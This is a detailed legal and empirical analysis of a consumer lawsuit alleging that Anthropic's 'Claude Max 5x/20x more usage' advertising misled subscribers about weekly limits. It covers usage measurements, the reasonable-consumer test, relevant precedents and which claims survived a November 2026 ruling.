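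A more serious weakness is that the figures are old. Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and Kahn bought his Max plans months after the emails. The order published by Justia shows that his lawyers still used the Sonnet 4 calculation in the consolidated complaint of September 2026. The calculation is most relevant to people who subscribed to Max in the late summer of 2025, when the weekly limits were new.

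### What subscribers measured

Several subscribers have tried to measure the limits. The most detailed log is in Dobrushskiy's *Claude Max $100 vs $200*. Dobrushskiy runs Botfarm, an open-source program that assigns coding jobs to Claude Code agents. About once a minute, it records the account's usage as two percentages, one for the five-hour session and one for the week. Dobrushskiy changed from Max 5x to Max 20x at the end of February 2026, so the log's 3,664 readings cover both plans within eight days.

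Dobrushskiy added up every rise in the session percentage and compared the total with the rise in the weekly percentage. In five days on Max 5x, the agents used the equivalent of 9.76 full sessions and 80% of the week's allowance. One full session therefore used 8.2% of the week's allowance, which covered about 12 full sessions. A second, shorter period on the same plan gave 8.9% per session. On Max 20x, the agents used the equivalent of 1.46 full sessions and 22% of the week's allowance, or 15.1% per session, so the allowance covered about 6.6 full sessions.

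To compare the plans, Dobrushskiy assumed that a Max 20x session was four times as large as a Max 5x session, as the plans' names imply. In the same units as before, Max 20x allowed 132 units a week (6.6 sessions of 20) and Max 5x allowed 61 (12.2 sessions of 5). Max 20x therefore gave about 2.2 times the weekly usage for twice the price, a saving of about 7% per unit. Dobrushskiy advised people who needed short bursts of heavy use to pay for the $200 plan, and those who mainly hit the weekly limit to stay on the $100 plan.

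The log can't show whether either Max plan gave the advertised multiple of Pro, because Dobrushskiy had no Pro account to compare with. The Max 20x part covers less than two days, and about 95% of the work used Opus models. Dobrushskiy also didn't test the assumption about session sizes.

The 15.1% figure does support Kahn's observation, since it almost exactly matches his, and it also helps date the observation. After Anthropic doubled the session limit on May 6, a full session should have used about 30% of the weekly limit. That share should have fallen to about 20% a week later, when the company raised the weekly limit. (Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* shows that the company later extended this increase to the end of August.) If Anthropic made no other changes, Kahn probably saw 15% in his first two weeks on Max 20x, before the doubling, so the larger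 sessions in May don't explain it.

Another subscriber, whom Kahn's lawyers quote without a name or date, compared the two Max plans using ccusage, a tool that reads Claude Code's log files on the user's computer. This person estimated that Max 20x gave "roughly 1.4 to 2.5x" the weekly usage of Max 5x. The range may be so wide because ccusage adds up tokens, while Anthropic may count some kinds of tokens less than others, or not at all.

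A third subscriber used half of a week's Max 20x allowance by the third day. This person reported working "just as heavily" the week before on Max 5x and running out only on Saturday. The complaint is better evidence of the subscriber's surprise than of the allowance's size, because people are poor judges of how much computing power they use, and larger sessions let them do more without being interrupted. It doesn't establish the literal implication that Max 20x gave hardly any more per week than Max 5x.

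All these sources allow a comparison between the two Max plans:

| Evidence | Date | Max 20x weekly usage as a multiple of Max 5x |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the plans' names | – | 4 |
| Anthropic's emails, Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's emails, Opus 4 | July 2025 | 1.1–1.6 |
| Subscriber using ccusage | Not given | 1.4–2.5 |
| Dobrushskiy's log | February–March 2026 | 2.2 |

Max 20x costs twice as much as Max 5x, so it is cheaper per unit of usage only if it delivers more than twice as much usage, and it saves 50% only if it delivers four times as much. The highest estimate is 2.5 times as much, which gives a saving of 20%.

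### A measurement that favors Anthropic

The comparison with Pro is less certain, because one analysis conflicts with the emails. *Researcher Reverse-Engineers Claude's Pricing Through Floating-Point Side Channel* (2026) summarizes the work of a researcher who recovered the limits from numbers Anthropic's servers sent out by accident. According to the summary, Max 5x gave 6 times as much usage as Pro per session and 8 times as much per week.

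When Claude answered a message, the server also sent the fraction of the allowance the subscriber had used. The method relied on a small oversight, which was that for a time the server didn't round this number. One value was 0.16327272727272726, which is 449 divided by 2,750 to the limit of the computer's precision. If Anthropic counts usage in whole units, the full allowance must be a multiple of 2,750 units, and readings with other denominators narrow it down further. The researcher found the fractions with a Stern–Brocot tree, an arrangement of all fractions that lets a program quickly find the simplest one matching a given decimal. The servers now round the numbers, so nobody can repeat the measurement this way.

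When it works, this method is better than counting hours because it recovers the allowance itself. Its result would count against the plaintiffs. The summary appeared on January 29, 2026, a few weeks after Kahn bought Max 5x. If the limits were the same throughout that month, his plan gave him more than five times Pro's weekly usage. The finding could matter even more for Smith, who says he had to ration his usage after upgrading to Max 5x, depending on when he subscribed.

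Combining this result with Dobrushskiy's log gives a rough figure for Max 20x. If Max 5x gave 8 times Pro's weekly usage and Max 20x gave 2.2 times as much as Max 5x, Max 20x gave about 17 times Pro's. But Dobrushskiy's figure is based on the assumption that a Max 5x session is five times a Pro session, and the researcher found six. With that correction, Max 20x gave about 14 times Pro's weekly usage. Both estimates are well above the 6 times that Kahn's lawyers calculate, but below 20 times.

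The "Save 50%" claim is also inconsistent with these figures. Max 5x would cost $12.50 per unit of Pro's usage, and Max 20x between about $11.60 and $13.90. The summary describes Max 5x as the best value of the plans, which couldn't be true if Max 20x cost half as much per unit.

Two explanations could plausibly reconcile 8 times with the 3.5 times in the emails. Anthropic may have changed the weekly limits between August 2025 and January 2026. Dobrushskiy mentions changes in September 2025 and later. Or the hours may have understated the Max plans after all, because Max subscribers use more computing power per hour. They would have to use about 2.3 times as much on Max 5x and between 2.4 and 2.9 times as much on Max 20x. Those figures are similar enough to make this explanation credible, despite the neat ranges in the emails. One researcher's result, known from a short summary, isn't enough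 to decide between the two explanations.

### The records that would settle it

Anthropic must already have the answer, because its system has to divide recorded usage by an allowance to show subscribers what percentage of their weekly limit they have used. With a dated history of the session and weekly allowances on Pro, Max 5x and Max 20x since August 28, 2025, the plaintiffs could calculate every usage multiple by dividing each Max allowance by the matching Pro allowance. They would also need to know how the system counts tokens from different models and whether any model had a separate cap. Anthropic now states that Max, formerly Max 5x, gives five times Pro's usage every week as well as every five hours, but this describes only the current plan.

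The working papers behind the July 2025 emails would also help, by showing whether Anthropic derived the hours from the allowances or from how its subscribers used Claude. Account records would show how many Max subscribers ever reached the weekly limit and how many full sessions they had used by then.

Subscribers could also learn about their usage limits without Anthropic's help. Botfarm's *The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)* describes recording each job's metered price alongside the weekly usage percentage over 80 coding tasks. Anyone who did this on all three plans in the same week could compare the plans' allowances directly, but only for that week.

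An old usage log from a Pro account would be the most useful evidence of how much Max 20x delivered in the past. If a full Max 20x session used 15% of the plan's weekly limit and was 20 times the size of a Pro session, the ratio between the two plans' weekly limits depends only on how much of Pro's weekly limit a full Pro session used. If that share was also 15%, Max 20x gave 20 times Pro's weekly usage. A share of about 4.5% would confirm the lawyers' figure of 6 times, and a share of 11–13% would support the higher estimates from early 2026.

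## Would a reasonable customer read "20x more usage" as a monthly promise?

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled on November 6, 2026 that a reasonable customer could plausibly read "20x more usage" as a monthly promise. No one has yet decided whether customers actually read it that way. The screens where people bought Max showed a monthly price but didn't say what period "20x more usage" covered. Customers who followed a footnote through two links could find a help page that applied the multiples to sessions.

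Anthropic's best argument is that many Max buyers already use Claude and know its five-hour limit. The plaintiffs' best argument is that even the help page didn't specify how much more usage customers would get in a week.

### From the pricing page to payment

Kahn's original *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) reproduces the purchase screens in order. The home page invited visitors to "Get started with Claude Code". To create an account, they had to tick a box accepting Anthropic's consumer terms and acceptable use policy. They then reached a page headed "Plans that grow with you", where the main selling point for Max was "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026), a screenshot of the pricing page from May 29, 2026, about two weeks before Kahn sued, shows the same promise.

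On one of the main sales pages, an asterisk after "more usage" pointed to a footnote at the bottom that began "Usage limits apply". The rest of the footnote covered taxes and Anthropic's right to change its prices and plans. A customer who read it would learn that usage was limited, but not that there were two limits or that one was weekly.

After clicking "Get Max plan", customers chose between the two Max plans on a screen that repeated both multiples next to the prices and the "Save 50%" label. Further down, they entered their payment details and ticked another box, agreeing that Anthropic would charge their card "on a recurring monthly basis" until they canceled. The complaint quotes no other period of time from the purchase screens, except in the prices.

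Existing subscribers upgraded in the desktop app by opening their billing page and clicking "adjust plan". This brought up a page like the one new customers saw, but without the free plan. Choosing Max then led to a screen that also resembled the new customers' version, with details of the subscriber's current plan added. Kahn says he saw a screen like this both times he upgraded. This matters because upgrading customers have already used Claude under its limits, so unlike new customers, they have more than the sales pages to go on.

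### The help pages behind the footnote

The words "usage limits" in the footnote linked to a page called "Usage limit best practices", which began with links to other pages. One, labeled "Max plan", led to an article about the larger allowances on Max. The article explained that weekly limits reset after seven days. It also used the word "session", which Kahn's lawyers say Anthropic left undefined there.

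This article is probably the per-session disclosure that Anthropic relies on, since it is two links from the sales page. A third link led to "How do usage and length limits work?", where Anthropic compared usage to a "conversation budget" and explained how much text Claude can handle at once and how to buy more usage.

Kahn's lawyers stress that customers could subscribe without opening any of these pages. Monica Vaca made a similar point to The Verge about the number of links people had to click, saying, "This is hard for consumers."

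A careful customer who clicked through would learn that Max 20x gives 20 times Pro's usage per session and that a weekly limit also applies, but not how large the weekly limit was. It might have been 20 times Pro's weekly limit, six times, or the same. Kahn's lawyers argue that a reasonable reader of the Max article would assume it was 20 times, and so would expect 20 times Pro's usage over a month "or at least" a week.

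The objection is good because the dispute is about the size of the weekly limit as well as its existence. A customer who knows about the weekly limit can still be wrong about how much usage $200 buys. According to the complaint, Anthropic's website quantified the Max allowances only by comparing them with Pro. Anthropic gave figures in hours in its July 2025 emails, but only to existing subscribers.

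### Two readings of the same words

Kahn's lawyers argue that because Anthropic charges by the month, a customer comparing Pro at $20 with Max 20x at $200 is comparing what each plan provides in a month. They say that "usage" ordinarily means the computing resources available over each subscription period, and that Anthropic didn't explain that it meant anything else. The "Save 50%" label fits this reading, since it compares two monthly prices.

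As a fallback, the lawyers argue that the promise covered at least a week, which would serve them almost as well. Claude's allowance resets every week on every plan, so subscribers who use each week's allowance in full get the same multiple over a month as over a week.

Some customers understood the promise this way. Engadget quotes a Reddit commenter who expected 20 times Pro's weekly usage, "because weekly usage is what I'm paying for", and learned otherwise only from a Reddit post.

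Anthropic set out its reading in two motions to dismiss. In the first, directed at Kahn alone, the company argued that its plan terms clearly referred to extra usage per session and that any other conclusion required "impermissible leaps", as Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026). It asked the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would have prevented Kahn from refiling it. The second motion answered the consolidated complaint that Kahn and Smith filed together. Anthropic argued that its website disclosed both the weekly limits and the rules for adjusting them, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026).

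One of the "leaps" is presumably the assumption that because the fee is monthly, the multiple must be too, which doesn't always follow. An internet provider charges by the month for a connection that is "20 times faster", and nobody takes the speed to be a monthly quantity. But if a phone company offers "20 times more data" for a monthly fee, most people would expect twenty times as much data over the month. Anthropic treats usage somewhat like speed, as a measure of how much a customer can do within a short period, while the plaintiffs treat it like data, as a total for the month.

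The plain meaning of "more usage" seems closer to data, since people use an amount of something, and Anthropic itself shows subscribers how much of their weekly amount is left. The product's history helps Anthropic, because until the weekly limits began in August 2025, anyone who knew how Claude worked had reason to think of usage in sessions. But Kahn bought both of his Max plans after the weekly limits began.

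If the monthly reading adds a period that Anthropic never mentioned on the sales page, so does Anthropic's per-session reading. A customer could see the monthly price on the same screen, but would have had to look elsewhere for an explanation of five-hour sessions.

Anthropic also argued that it "never promised" fixed usage rates, in the words of Law360's headline. This doesn't defeat the plaintiffs' main complaint, because Anthropic could change the usage amounts and still keep the multiple. Halving the weekly allowance on both Pro and Max 20x, for example, would leave the multiple unchanged. The argument is more useful against the separate complaint, which Tse rejected, that Anthropic tightened limits in the middle of billing periods.

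A better version of Anthropic's argument is that "20x more usage" describes how much a subscriber can use when they need it. Subscribers who use up too few sessions to reach the weekly limit also get the full multiple over a month. But the legal question is what the advertising led people to expect, and customers can be misled about an allowance even if they don't use all of it.

### What the reasonable consumer test requires

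To win under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA), the plaintiffs must show that Anthropic's advertising could mislead a significant portion of the public, or of the customers it was aimed at, "acting reasonably in the circumstances". The courts have set no percentage for a significant portion. The plaintiffs don't need to show that most customers misread the advertising, but a few careless misreadings aren't enough.

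The test is objective, so it doesn't depend on what Kahn or Smith personally believed. Their beliefs still matter because they must separately show that they relied on the advertising. The test also doesn't require them to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. California law covers statements that are literally true but misleading, so Anthropic can't win simply by proving that Max 20x gave exactly 20 times Pro's usage in each session, which the plaintiffs largely accept.

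On the motion to dismiss, Tse had to decide only whether the alleged facts made deception plausible, which means more than possible but much less than proved. In the order published by Justia, he noted that courts rarely dismiss CLRA claims at this stage for failing the test, because whether an advertisement deceives people is usually a question of fact. A judge may dismiss such a claim only if the advertisement's wording makes deception impossible to prove. Tse wrote that this "isn't one of those rare cases".

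He reasoned that because subscribers pay monthly, they would plausibly expect the multiples to apply to each month. He contrasted that expectation with the lower weekly multiples in the plaintiffs' table, and cited customers' complaints as signs that at least some people were confused.

Anthropic responded that such confusion was neither widespread nor reasonable because its website disclosed both limits, pointing to the asterisk and the help page. Tse wasn't persuaded. He wrote that the per-session disclosure was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages", as Constantin quotes from Courthouse News. Radar Digital adds that he contrasted this with the sales page's own notice, which mentioned usage limits without explaining that the multiples applied only to sessions.

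Tse held only that this disclosure, which was behind two links, didn't defeat the claim at the start of the case, not that such a disclosure can never count. He also did not find that the monthly reading is correct, that many customers shared it, or that the weekly allowances were as small as the plaintiffs calculate. If Anthropic produces evidence that customers understood the session limit, a jury could accept his reasoning and still decide that the advertising wasn't misleading.

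His reasoning from the monthly fee is also fairly brief, given how much his conclusion depends on it. Customers don't always measure a service by its billing period, as the example of internet speed shows, and some Pro subscribers pay for a year at a time. The inference easily makes the monthly reading plausible, but to prove deception, the plaintiffs will need evidence of how customers read the words.

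### How courts have treated similar advertising

Tse relied on two recent decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind his court, for the general rule that dismissal is rare. But the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in full in one of those cases and in part in the other. The facts of the two cases show where Anthropic's argument could succeed.

*Bodenburg v. Apple* (2025) also concerned how much of a digital service a monthly fee buys. Apple gives every iCloud user 5 gigabytes of free storage. Lisa Bodenburg paid for a 200-gigabyte plan and expected a total of 205, but she got 200. She sued for breach of contract and under the same California consumer statutes that Kahn uses. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of all her claims, because Apple hadn't promised 200 gigabytes on top of the free 5, and a reasonable consumer wouldn't have been deceived.

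Anthropic can argue that Kahn makes the same mistake, since both customers assumed a promise that the company never made. Apple supplied the 200 gigabytes it advertised. Anthropic advertised 20 times Pro's usage and, on this view, kept that promise by supplying 20 times as much in each session.

However, an iCloud customer with 200 gigabytes has that amount every day, week and month, so Apple's number was accurate over any period. Anthropic's number is accurate for a session but, on the plaintiffs' figures, not for a week. The alleged shortfall is also much larger in Anthropic's case. Bodenburg was missing 5 gigabytes of an expected 205, or about 2%. A Max 20x subscriber who expected 20 times Pro's weekly usage and got 6 times was missing 70%.

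*Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark* (2024) is the more important case for the asterisk. Summer Whiteside bought Kimberly-Clark baby wipes labeled "plant-based" and sued because they contained synthetic ingredients. The company used two kinds of front label. One had an asterisk after "plant-based wipes" that led to a statement, also on the front, that the wipes were at least 70% plant-based by weight. The other had no asterisk.

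The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims about the wipes with the asterisk, because no reasonable shopper who saw that label would think the wipes were entirely plant-based. It revived the claims about the wipes without an asterisk, because a shopper could plausibly take "plant-based" on those packages to mean completely plant-based and see no reason to check the back. The company therefore couldn't rely on the fuller information printed there.

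Under the court's rule, a judge can also consider the back of a package when the front label is ambiguous, meaning reasonable shoppers would need more information before deciding what it means. If the front seems to make a clear promise, small print elsewhere can't defeat the claim at this early stage. An asterisk matters because it warns shoppers that a qualification follows.

This gives Anthropic a serious argument. It put an asterisk after "more usage", and even without the asterisk, "20x more usage" is arguably ambiguous because it doesn't specify a period of time. Under *Whiteside*, a customer in doubt should look at the rest of the information, including the help page about sessions.

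But Kimberly-Clark's asterisk led to the missing fact, 70%, on the same side of the package, while Anthropic's led to "Usage limits apply". That statement is compatible with both readings of the multiple, because a plan with 20 times Pro's weekly allowance would also have usage limits. To learn more, a customer had to leave the purchase screens and open two further pages, while a shopper in a store only has to turn the package over. Tse's remark about the two hyperlinks fits this distinction. It would be harder to defend if the footnote had said that the multiples applied to five-hour sessions and that there were separate weekly limits.

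Anthropic could also cite *Moore v. Trader Joe's* (2021), another Ninth Circuit decision. The grocery chain sold a jar labeled "100% New Zealand Manuka Honey", although tests indicated that only about 60% of the honey came from manuka flowers. The court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit, reasoning that beekeepers can't make bees visit only one kind of flower, that the price was low for a purer honey, and that people who seek out a specialist product can be expected to know something about it. Claude Max is also a specialist product, and at $100 or $200 a month, its buyers have more reason to find out what they are getting than someone buying a jar of honey.

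That comparison also has limits. A honey buyer could work out from general knowledge that the literal claim was impossible, but a Claude plan could provide 20 times as much usage in a week, and Anthropic set the weekly limit itself.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against AT&T that more closely resembles Kahn's. AT&T had sold smartphone plans with "unlimited" data, but from 2011 it sharply slowed the connections of customers on those plans who used more than a certain amount in a billing period, in some cases as little as 2 gigabytes. The FTC sued in 2014, alleging that AT&T had slowed at least 3.5 million customers, often by 80% or 90%. The slowdowns made ordinary tasks such as watching video or finding directions difficult.

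AT&T's answer resembled Anthropic's. It said it had told customers about the slowdowns through bill notices and a widely reported press release. It could also say that the advertising was literally true, because slowed customers could still use as much data as they liked. The FTC replied, in effect, that a limit that makes a service much less useful should appear next to the promise it qualifies.

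No court decided whether the advertising was deceptive. The two sides spent years disputing whether the FTC had authority over AT&T, and the Ninth Circuit confirmed in 2018 that it did. In 2019 AT&T agreed to pay $60 million for partial refunds. It also agreed that its data advertising would disclose any restriction on speed or amount prominently, not in fine print or behind hyperlinks.

The settlement therefore isn't a precedent that Tse has to follow, and it arose under federal law. But it shows that the consumer regulator considered a hyperlink a poor place to disclose a major limit on a monthly plan, years before Anthropic wrote its sales pages. AT&T's wording was worse in one respect, because "unlimited" is an absolute claim and most people would take a data cap or a slowdown to contradict it. "20x more usage than Pro" is openly relative to another plan's limits. Anyone reading it can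 see that Max has limits too, but can't tell what period the comparison covers.

### What a survey and Anthropic's records could show

Both sides now need evidence about customers. The plaintiffs have a handful of complaints, which were enough for the motion but may not be enough later. In *Clemens v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a case about faulty car engines, the Ninth Circuit said that plaintiffs don't have to offer consumer surveys, but that a few isolated examples of people being deceived are insufficient. Frustrated Reddit posts show that some customers misunderstood the limits, but they can't show how many did, since customers who understood the limits had no reason to post.

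A well-designed survey could show how customers read the phrase. Researchers would show people the actual purchase screens and ask what "20x more usage than Pro" means, first in their own words and then by choosing from a list of time periods. A second group would see the same screens with "per five-hour session" added. Some people in that group would still answer "per week" or "per month" out of haste or guesswork, so the researchers would subtract their share from the first group's. If, hypothetically, 60% of the first group and 25% of the second gave one of those answers, the wording would have misled about 35%.

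In federal false advertising suits between competitors, courts have often treated net figures of around 15% or 20% as meaningful. California's test has no such threshold, but a net figure of 35% would be strong evidence for the plaintiffs, while 5% would support Anthropic's view that the confusion is rare.

The value of a survey would depend largely on whom the researchers ask. The test takes into account how an advertiser's target customers would understand a claim, and Anthropic aimed Max at frequent users. A survey of the general public would include many people who have never reached a session limit, so Anthropic would object to it. A survey of Pro subscribers considering an upgrade would be more persuasive. It should report separately on people who had already reached one of Pro's limits.

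Knowing about both limits could make a weekly or monthly reading more natural to those experienced users, although Anthropic would expect them to think in sessions. A Pro subscriber who keeps running into the weekly limit and sees an offer of "5x more usage" has good reason to expect five times as much weekly usage. That subscriber can know that both limits exist without knowing which one the offer multiplies.

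Kahn knew from using the cheaper Max 5x plan that weekly limits existed, but not how they would change on Max 20x. He had been on Max 5x for more than three months when he upgraded, and he says he monitored his usage during that time. He could have known what share of his weekly allowance a full session used, which Dobrushskiy's log puts at about 8% on that plan. If Max 20x had quadrupled both the session and weekly limits, a full session would still have used about 8%. Kahn saw 15%, but only after he had paid for the upgrade.

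For other questions, Anthropic's records could provide more direct evidence than a survey. They may show how many buyers opened the "usage limits" link before paying, and how many then reached the Max article. If only one buyer in a hundred reached the article, it can't have corrected many misunderstandings. If a large share did, Anthropic could compare their later complaints with those of customers who never saw it.

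Support requests would show how often subscribers asked why 20 times the usage ran out so quickly, and when the company first noticed the pattern. Drafts and tests of the sales page could matter even more. In the AT&T case, the FTC cited the company's own focus groups, in which customers objected that "unlimited should mean unlimited". If Anthropic tested "per session" on the sales page and found that fewer people bought Max, the plaintiffs would have good evidence that customers thought the wording without it promised more. Anthropic's best evidence, stronger than anything on its help pages, would be tests showing that buyers already took the multiples to be per session.

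## Which of the other legal claims survived, and why?

Three claims survived Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's ruling of November 6, 2026: Smith's claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA), and the plaintiffs' claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. Tse dismissed Kahn's own CLRA claim and the claims under the False Advertising Law (FAL) and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The plaintiffs may rewrite and refile the dismissed claims.

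All three surviving claims can lead to damages. The FAL and UCL let private plaintiffs ask only for their money back and an order against the advertising. Kahn is in a weaker position than Smith because, unless he revives his CLRA claim, he has only the two claims that don't depend on a consumer statute.

### Is a Claude subscription a "good" or a "service"?

Kahn's original complaint accuses Anthropic of four practices that the CLRA bans:

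- misstating the characteristics or quantity of what it sells
- advertising something without intending to sell it as advertised
- advertising without intending to meet the demand it could reasonably expect
- telling customers that it had supplied what it described when it hadn't

The claim that Anthropic misstated a quantity is the simplest to prove, because the plaintiffs don't have to show what Anthropic intended. The ban on failing to meet expected demand exempts advertisements that disclose a limit on quantity. Anthropic could argue that its footnote, "Usage limits apply", was such a disclosure.

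This matters only if the CLRA covers Claude subscriptions. The statute applies to goods, which it defines as tangible items, and to services, which it defines as work, labor and services for non-business use. Anthropic argued that Max was neither a good nor a service.

Courts have accepted similar arguments before. In *Fairbanks v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that life insurance is neither a good nor a service under the CLRA, because a policy isn't a tangible item and an insurer's promise to pay after a death isn't work or labor. A federal judge in San Jose took a similar view of downloaded antivirus software in *Ferrington v. McAfee* (2010).

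Kahn's lawyers prepared for this by arguing both possibilities. They mainly argued that Max is a service, noting that Anthropic's own consumer terms repeatedly use that word. As an alternative, they argued that Max is a tangible item because it causes "a physical change to computer hardware". This description of a subscription is strained, but it makes sense as a response to rulings that software is too intangible to be a good.

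Tse rejected Anthropic's argument, according to the order published by Justia. The plaintiffs needed a subscription to count as either a good or a service, and "service" fits much better. A Claude subscriber pays for Anthropic's machines to do new work for each request and gets no copy of the model, whereas a customer who downloads a program gets a copy to run on their own computer. The lawsuit is about how much of that work $100 or $200 buys. If subscriptions like this fell outside the CLRA, so would much of what people now buy online.

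### Did Kahn and Smith buy Max for personal use?

The CLRA protects only consumers, meaning individuals who buy something for "personal, family or household purposes". A freelance programmer who buys Max to write software for clients isn't a consumer under this definition, even if the advertising misled them. Anthropic argued that neither plaintiff qualified. Tse agreed about Kahn but not about Smith. He thought Kahn hadn't given enough detail to show that his use was personal rather than commercial.

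Kahn's original complaint covers the issue in one sentence, which says, in the statute's own words, that he used his plans for personal, family or household purposes. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a judge must accept the facts in a complaint but not statements that merely repeat a legal requirement. Tse ruled on the later consolidated complaint, which evidently didn't add enough.

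The other details in Kahn's original complaint could describe either a hobby or a job. He wanted Claude Code for "computer programming tasks", needed more usage "to manage his projects", and had to ration it or buy more so that he could "complete his work". His spending doesn't settle the question either, although $200 a month is a lot to spend on a hobby.

His lawyers could point out that Anthropic offers Max as an individual plan and sells separate commercial plans, Team and Enterprise, which suggests that Max is a consumer product. But whether the CLRA applies depends on why a particular person bought something, and many people use individual plans for paid work.

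Smith's claim survived because Tse found that Anthropic's argument failed as applied to him. His allegations about personal use must have been detailed enough for this stage of the case. Like Kahn, he says the limits affected how he "worked", so that word alone didn't defeat his claim. Anthropic can raise the issue again with evidence. It could question Smith under oath about what he used Claude for, and his account records may show what kind of programs he was writing.

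Kahn may be able to fix the problem by saying what his projects were, whether anyone paid him for them, who paid for the subscription, and whether he deducted it as a business expense. But his lawyers can allege only what they have grounds to believe is true. If he used Max mainly to earn money, more detail will weaken his CLRA claim, and Smith will have to pursue that claim without him.

### Negligent misrepresentation

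Negligent misrepresentation doesn't depend on personal use, so Kahn can pursue it even if he bought Max for business. The plaintiffs have to prove that Anthropic made a false statement without reasonable grounds, that it meant customers to rely on the statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Kahn's original complaint identifies three statements as false: the 5x claim, the 20x claim and the "Save 50%" label. It says Anthropic had no reasonable grounds for believing them because its own July 2025 emails contradicted them. It also says Anthropic meant customers to rely on the multiples, since they were central to how it marketed Max.

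Anthropic's main defense to the whole case was that "5x" and "20x" referred to sessions, which would make the advertising true. Tse found the advertising plausibly misleading and, as Constantin reported, allowed the negligent misrepresentation claim to proceed. Several parts of that claim could still fail later.

One question is whether Anthropic was careless. The company sets the limits itself, so it can hardly say it didn't know the weekly multiples. But it can say it meant the phrase to refer to sessions and had good reason to think it was true in that sense. The plaintiffs would then have to show that Anthropic should have realized customers would understand the phrase differently. Complaints from subscribers would help them, especially any Anthropic received before Kahn and Smith upgraded.

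The plaintiffs must also show that the multiples were statements of fact and not just promises, because California law doesn't recognize a claim for negligent false promise. In *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a state appeals court rejected a negligent misrepresentation claim over an insurer's alleged promise to pay for car repairs, because a promise about the future isn't a statement about an existing fact. "20x more usage than Pro" can be either, since it describes a plan that already exists and also tells buyers what they will receive after they pay. The plaintiffs treat it as a fact for this claim and a promise for the contract claim, and federal rules allow them to argue both.

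Reasonable reliance is probably the hardest part for Kahn. He had used Claude for months before each upgrade, so Anthropic can argue that he should have known how the limits worked. His lawyers answer that "massive information asymmetries" left customers with no way to check Anthropic's claims. This is a good answer for the weekly multiples, since a subscriber could learn little about one plan's limits from using another.

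### Breach of contract

To win on breach of contract, the plaintiffs must show that they had a contract with Anthropic, that they kept their side of it, that Anthropic didn't keep its side, and that this cost them money. The dispute is over what Anthropic agreed to provide, since nobody doubts that subscribers who paid for Max had some kind of contract.

The plaintiffs say the advertised multiples were part of the contract. According to Kahn's original complaint, customers paid $100 or $200 a month, and Anthropic broke the contract by not supplying five or twenty times Pro's usage "per month (or per week, in the alternative)". The plaintiffs rely on the sales page's promise of "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", to which their lawyers added the time periods.

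Tse let the claim proceed despite Anthropic's argument, reported by Law360, that it "never promised" fixed usage rates. Early in the order, he writes that Anthropic "promises" Max subscribers the two multiples. That passage describes the plans rather than interpreting the contract, so the plaintiffs can't treat it as a ruling in their favor.

An advertisement doesn't automatically become part of a contract. Companies often argue that only the formal terms count, and Anthropic's customers had to accept its consumer terms before they could subscribe. But Anthropic repeated the usage multiples on the screen where customers agreed to pay, which helps the plaintiffs. Without those multiples, it is hard to say what a Max customer was paying an extra $80 or $180 a month for.

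If the multiples are part of the contract, a jury may have to decide which period they cover. To win on the contract, the plaintiffs must show that the monthly or weekly reading is the right one, whereas they can win the consumer claim under the CLRA even if Anthropic's reading is literally correct. California courts can interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, but usually only when other evidence of what the two sides meant doesn't settle the question.

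The contract claim is easier in other ways. The plaintiffs don't need to prove that Anthropic was careless, and it doesn't matter whether they used Claude for business.

### Anthropic's right to change its plans

The footnote on the sales page also said, "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion." Anthropic relied on its rules for adjusting limits, which it said its website disclosed, according to the Reuters report summarized in 凤凰网's *每月200美元却不是20倍？* (2026). If customers agreed that the limits could change, Anthropic can argue that it never owed them a particular amount of usage.

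A right to change a plan is different from a right to supply less than the plan promises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pro allows 10 units of usage a week and Max 20x allows 60 throughout a subscriber's first month. If the contract promised twenty times Pro's weekly usage, the subscriber should have had 200 units a week and was 140 short from the start. The footnote wouldn't excuse that shortfall, because Anthropic hadn't changed the plan.

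Kahn says he never received the advertised multiples, so his contract claim resembles this example and doesn't conflict with Anthropic's right to change its plans.

The footnote matters more to the separate complaint that Anthropic tightened limits during months customers had already paid for. Such a reduction can leave the multiple unchanged and still give subscribers less usage than they had when they paid.

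### The FAL and UCL claims

Under the FAL, the plaintiffs must show that Anthropic knew, or should have known with reasonable care, that its advertising was untrue or misleading. They challenge the same three statements as in the negligent misrepresentation claim.

Kahn's original complaint alleges all three kinds of practice that the UCL covers. It says Anthropic's conduct was unlawful because it broke the CLRA and the FAL and amounted to negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. It says the conduct was also unfair, because it harmed consumers substantially and no benefit outweighed the harm, and fraudulent, because it was likely to deceive people about what the plans contained and really cost.

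According to Mealey's, Anthropic argued in its first motion to dismiss that the "impermissible leaps" in the deception theory also defeated the unfair competition claims.

Tse dismissed the FAL and UCL claims, but neither Constantin nor Radar Digital explains why. The reason probably wasn't a failure to show misleading advertising, because California courts use the same reasonable consumer test for it under the FAL, the UCL and the CLRA, and Tse found that the plaintiffs had met that test. Smith's surviving CLRA claim could also support a UCL claim, since the UCL treats a violation of another law as an unlawful practice.

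A common obstacle to such claims in federal court is the traditional rule that a court grants an equitable remedy only if a legal one would be inadequate. Legal remedies are mainly damages. Equitable remedies include restitution (giving money back) and injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something). The rule also protects the right to a jury, because juries decide claims for damages while judges decide claims for equitable relief.

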